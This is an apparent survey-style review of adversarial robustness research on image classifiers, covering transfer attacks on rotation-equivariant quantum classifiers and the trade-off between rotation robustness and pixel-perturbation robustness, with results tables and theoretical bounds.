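*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* tested classifiers designed for quantum computers. The attacker, who had no access to the quantum classifier, trained an ordinary classifier on similar data, used FGSM or PGD to alter images so that they fooled it, and then gave those images to the quantum classifier. Attacks made with even a simple linear classifier often fooled the quantum one.

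The study traces this weakness to particular features. The quantum classifier samples pixel values along rings around the centre of the image, and its symmetry restricts it to information that rotation leaves unchanged, such as the average brightness of each ring. An attacker can shift this average very efficiently, because adding 0.01 to every value in a ring raises the average by the full 0.01. Rotation also leaves the added pattern unchanged, so the symmetry offers no protection against it.

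The quantum classifier was least robust on the datasets where it relied most on these averages. When the researchers removed them from its final measurement, its accuracy rose under attacks created with all four kinds of classifier, with little loss on unaltered images. Relationships between values at different angles on the rings are also unchanged by rotation, but they were harder to attack. The classifier's resistance therefore depended on which rotation-invariant features it used.

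## Does more rotation robustness cost pixel robustness?

In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, training on a wider range of rotations made both ordinary and p4 networks easier to fool with small pixel changes. The rotated training images seem to cause this, and there is little evidence that built-in rotation symmetry reduces pixel robustness. In other studies, networks trained against both kinds of attack lost only a few points of resistance to each, but an attacker who combines rotation with pixel noise can still do much more damage.

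### Wider rotations in training

Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images rotated at random by up to θ in either direction, for values of θ from 0° to 180°. They then attacked the networks with PGD, the many-step pixel attack. They used a small CNN for MNIST, two standard CNNs (VGG16 and ResNet18) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet18 for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Each network also had a p4 version.

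When the ordinary network was trained on MNIST with rotations of up to 180° rather than none, its accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 fell from around 65% to 20%, according to the paper's *Supplementary Material*. The average distance from a test digit to the nearest point where the predicted label changes, estimated with the DeepFool attack, fell from about 5 to below 4. The curves for the other datasets show the same trend.

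The trend is visible on CIFAR-10 only at very small budgets, because none of these networks had adversarial training. At the usual budget of 8/255, VGG16 had almost no pixel robustness, scoring 0.05% when trained without rotations and 0.00% when trained with rotations over the full circle.

Kamath and colleagues measured rotation robustness as average accuracy over random rotations. Training VGG16 with random rotations from the full circle raised its accuracy on randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images from 33.99% to 83.78%. Its accuracy at each image's worst angle was probably much lower, as Gandikota and colleagues found for a similarly trained network. Kamath and colleagues' experiments therefore don't measure how much pixel robustness a network would lose by becoming robust to the worst rotation.

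### Symmetry or augmentation?

The p4 networks also became easier to fool as θ grew, but Kamath and colleagues show this only as curves, without giving the numbers. Each set of curves compares p4 networks that differ only in their training images, so the architecture can't have caused the decline. They attribute the loss of pixel robustness to "equivariant models and larger training augmentation", but their evidence supports only the larger augmentation as a cause.

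We could attribute the difference to symmetry only if the p4 and ordinary networks were otherwise alike and trained the same way, but the two MNIST networks are not well matched. They have the same number of filters in each layer, so the p4 network produces four times as many feature maps and has four times as many weights in most of its convolution layers. It also passes its features to an ordinary fully connected layer without pooling over orientations, so a quarter-turn can still change the predicted label. Wang, Uddin and colleagues found that p4 networks resisted PGD better than ordinary ones when neither was trained on rotated images, although their attack may have been too weak.

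Built-in symmetry could still reduce pixel robustness in the same way as augmentation. Singla and colleagues point out that using a shift-invariant network is similar to training a fully connected one on every shifted copy of the images. In both cases, the classifier has to separate whole orbits instead of single images, which may reduce the margin between classes.

An experiment with artificial data and a fully connected network tested how much the gap between classes matters. All the examples in a class shared a pattern, and the strength of that pattern set the gap between the two classes. With 200 examples per class, raising the strength from 0 to 0.3 increased the average distance to an adversarial example from 0.060 to 0.170. With 50 examples per class, the average distance at strength 0.3 was 0.181. The gap between the classes thus seemed to matter more than the number of independent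 directions in the data.

Singla and colleagues also compared networks trained on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an early CNN, gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 35% of the time and a fully connected network did so 29% of the time, compared with over 75% for ResNets. AlexNet and the fully connected network had lower clean accuracy but lost accuracy more slowly as the pixel attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, two vision transformers were less consistent under shifts than two ResNets but more robust to pixel attacks. These networks differ in many other ways, so the comparisons are only weak evidence that shift invariance reduces pixel robustness.

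Quarter-turn symmetry should also have a smaller effect than shift invariance because its orbits are much smaller. In Singla and colleagues' dot task, quarter-turn invariance would only halve the distance between the classes for a linear classifier, while full shift invariance divides it by 32 on a 32×32 image.

### Does pixel training cost rotation robustness?

Kamath and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training ordinary networks against PGD. As the perturbation budget used in training grew, random rotations changed the networks' predictions more often.

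The effect on accuracy is much smaller. Training VGG16 against PGD with a budget of 8/255 lowered its accuracy on unrotated CIFAR-10 images from 92.89% to 80.08%, but its accuracy on randomly rotated images fell only from 33.99% to 33.07%. This 0.92-point drop is about as large as the variation between training runs.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the worst case with their grid attack. The table gives percent accuracy with and without adversarial training on pixel noise.

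| Images | Training | Clean | Grid, shifts only | Grid, rotations only | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.31 | 89.80 | 70.98 | 26.02 |
| MNIST | pixel noise | 98.65 | 34.13 | 72.03 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 92.62 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixel noise | 80.21 | 59.02 | 20.98 | 6.02 |

On MNIST, pixel training made the network far more vulnerable to shifts but left its accuracy under the worst rotation almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy under the worst rotation by 4 points, but only because it also lowered clean accuracy. About 26% of the images that the network classified correctly without rotation stayed correct under every rotation, compared with 27% before pixel training. Engstrom and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness "largely orthogonal", which fits the rotation results better than the MNIST shift results.

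### How severe is the conflict in theory?

Kamath and colleagues prove that the two kinds of robustness conflict in a simplified model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. The model also has d weak features x_t, each normally distributed with mean 2c_t y/√d and variance 1.

The signs c_t come from a cyclic code, here a list of +1s and −1s that differs in many places from shifted copies of itself. A rotation moves the weak features around the list, by d/4 places for a quarter-turn, and leaves x₀ fixed, as if it were the centre pixel.

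Each weak feature carries very little information about the label, but the sum Σ c_t x_t has mean 2y√d and standard deviation √d, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time. This works only if the signs c_t are in the right order. When p is close to 1/2, the most accurate classifier for unrotated images scores at least 97% on them but at most 85% on rotated ones.

A pixel attacker with a budget of 4/√d can subtract 4c_t y/√d from every weak feature. This changes the weak features' means from 2c_t y/√d to −2c_t y/√d, as if the image belonged to the other class. After the attack, x₀ is the only feature that is still evidence for the correct label.

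Let S be the accuracy on randomly rotated images and A the accuracy under the worst pixel attack. The published theorem states that if A is at least 1 − η, then S is at most ηp/(1 − p), and that if S is at least 1 − η, then A is at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p. Both parts follow from one inequality:

A + ((1 − p)/p) S ≤ 1.

This is because attacked images of class +1 and untouched images of class −1 have the same distribution of weak features and differ only in the probabilities for x₀. Any input is therefore at least (1 − p)/p times as likely among the attacked images as among the untouched ones. Whenever the classifier correctly answers −1 for an untouched image, that answer is wrong for an identical attacked image. The same argument applies after a rotation.

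A classifier that uses only x₀ shows how weak this limit can be. Rotation doesn't affect it, and neither does the pixel attack if 4/√d is less than 1. It scores p on both rotated and attacked images, the best any classifier can do on both at once.

| p | Highest A if S is 100% | Accuracy of the x₀ classifier on either kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 33.3% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 66.7% | 75% |
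| 0.95 | 94.7% | 95% |

At p = 0.95, a classifier can therefore be highly accurate under both attacks. The conflict is severe only when p is near 1/2, where the one feature that survives both attacks predicts the label only slightly better than chance.

The model also doesn't show that pixel robustness makes a classifier bad at rotations. Changing each weak feature by 0 or ±4/√d can give unrotated images the same distribution as rotated ones, a fact that the *Supplementary Material* uses in another proof. The pixel attacker can therefore do at least as much damage as a rotation, so S is never lower than A. The inequality also holds if S is accuracy on unrotated images. In this model, pixel robustness conflicts with accuracy in general, not just on rotated images.

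*You can't have it all* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2020), an earlier draft, had a different main theorem, which is in the supplement of the published paper. According to the draft, accuracy on images rotated by random quarter-turns approaches 75% as p approaches 1/2 and A approaches 100%. No classifier can reach that limit, because A can't exceed p.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove a stronger conflict in a related model, with a result that covers worst-case rotations and shifts. In their model, the weak features are interchangeable, and the attacker can move the strong one to any of N positions. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. A classifier that relies on the strong feature can fail when that feature moves, while one that relies on the weak features is vulnerable to pixel noise. For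 any classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N.

The strong feature in the proof is a single number among many noisy ones, so it is hard to recognise after it moves, and the proof depends on this difficulty. In a photograph, a wheel or an eye covers many pixels, and a convolutional network can detect it in any position. The conflict may therefore be weaker for real images than in the theorem.

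### Training for both

Several studies have tried to train one network to resist both kinds of attack, but none reports results for a rotation-equivariant network trained this way.

Kamath and colleagues found that training for one kind of robustness and then the other fails because the second round of training erases the gains from the first. They propose a curriculum, CuSP, that rotates each training image at random and then perturbs it with PGD. The attacks get harder over three stages. In the version shown here, the rotation limit rises from 120° to 150° and then 180°, and the pixel budget from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255. The table gives percent accuracy for VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

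| Training | Clean | Random rotation | PGD, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.89 | 33.99 | 0.05 |
| rotations | 85.00 | 83.78 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 80.08 | 33.07 | 44.88 |
| PGD, then rotations | 85.46 | 83.99 | 0.00 |
| rotations, then PGD | 81.03 | 33.19 | 45.80 |
| PGD on rotated images | 54.60 | 53.69 | 32.79 |
| CuSP | 64.96 | 61.41 | 36.01 |
| rotations, then CuSP | 66.58 | 63.04 | 37.16 |

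CuSP did better on all three measures than training on the hardest rotations and pixel attacks from the start. Most of the gain on clean and rotated images came from raising the pixel budget gradually. The network scored 62.17% on clean images and 61.07% on rotated ones when it trained on the full rotation range from the start and only the pixel budget grew. It scored 58.08% and 55.54% when it trained with the full pixel budget from the start and only the rotation range grew.

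Adding rotations to PGD training lowered accuracy under PGD from 44.88% to 32.79%, but clean accuracy fell more. Accuracy under PGD therefore rose from 56% to 60% of clean accuracy. For ResNet18, this share rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 57% to 58%, and fell on CIFAR-100, from 41% to 38%. In these experiments, rotations seem to have lowered pixel robustness mainly by making the whole task harder. A weak attack is unlikely to explain the result, since using 100 PGD steps instead of 10 lowered VGG16's accuracy by less than 2 points.

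Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against the worst rotation and shift instead of random ones. Their "max" method creates two versions of each training image, one rotated and shifted and the other with pixel noise, then trains on whichever gives the higher loss. On CIFAR-10, with a pixel budget of 4/255, the resulting network scored 65.7% when the attacker could choose either attack for each image. Networks trained separately for each attack scored 71.0% against pixel noise and about 83% against rotations and shifts, so a single network could be expected to score at most 71.0% if the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict. On MNIST, the single network scored 83.8%, compared with an expected maximum of 91.4%.

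Some of this loss may come from the training method rather than from a true conflict. Tramèr and Boneh note that rotations and shifts leave black pixels at the edges of CIFAR-10 images. A system could detect these pixels and send each image to the network trained for the attack used on it. Its average accuracy over the two attacks would be about 77%, compared with 73.0% for their best jointly trained network.

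### Rotation and pixel noise together

An attacker can also rotate an image and then add pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who splits a single budget, for instance by using 40% of the permitted rotation and shift and 60% of the permitted pixel change. On MNIST, their "max" networks were 83.8% accurate against an attacker who had to choose one kind of attack and 62.6% accurate against one who could split the budget. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

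Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) consider this split an unreasonable restriction. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, they give the attacker both budgets in full. Their attack finds the worst of 300 combinations of rotation and shift, then adds pixel noise with Adaptive AutoAttack, a strong attack method.

They trained the networks with TRADES, which adds a penalty much like the KL penalty of Yang and colleagues. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Either" means the attacker picks the more damaging attack for each image, and "both" means the attacker combines the two.

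| Attacks in training | Clean | Rotation and shift | Pixel noise | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93.68 | 25.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| rotation and shift | 94.91 | 81.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| pixel noise | 84.92 | 18.51 | 53.01 | 10.55 | 3.52 |
| the worse of the two | 84.72 | 77.39 | 50.66 | 49.86 | 14.25 |
| both combined | 82.77 | 68.01 | 39.84 | 38.62 | 19.40 |
| random mix of all three | 83.65 | 76.01 | 49.45 | 49.17 | 35.33 |

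The network trained on a random mix of rotations and shifts, pixel noise, and the two combined scored 6 points below the specialist against rotations and shifts, and 4 points below the specialist against pixel noise. This suggests that the two kinds of robustness conflict only modestly when training covers both.

Combined attacks can lower accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from each attack alone. The network trained on the worse of the two attacks lost 7 points to rotations and shifts and 34 to pixel noise. If these losses had added up, it would have kept about 43% accuracy under the combined attack, but it kept only 14%. The network trained on the random mix kept 35%, much closer to the expected 42%. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, however, the losses roughly added up.

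Rowe and colleagues also prove that, in a two-class model similar to Tramèr and Boneh's, no linear classifier can beat 50% accuracy against the combined attack, even though a linear classifier can score above 99% on unaltered inputs. Deep networks may do better, but their measured accuracy under the combined attack is only an upper bound on their worst-case accuracy. The attack adds pixel noise only to the rotation and shift that does the most damage on its own, and a different rotation and shift might do more damage once noise is added.
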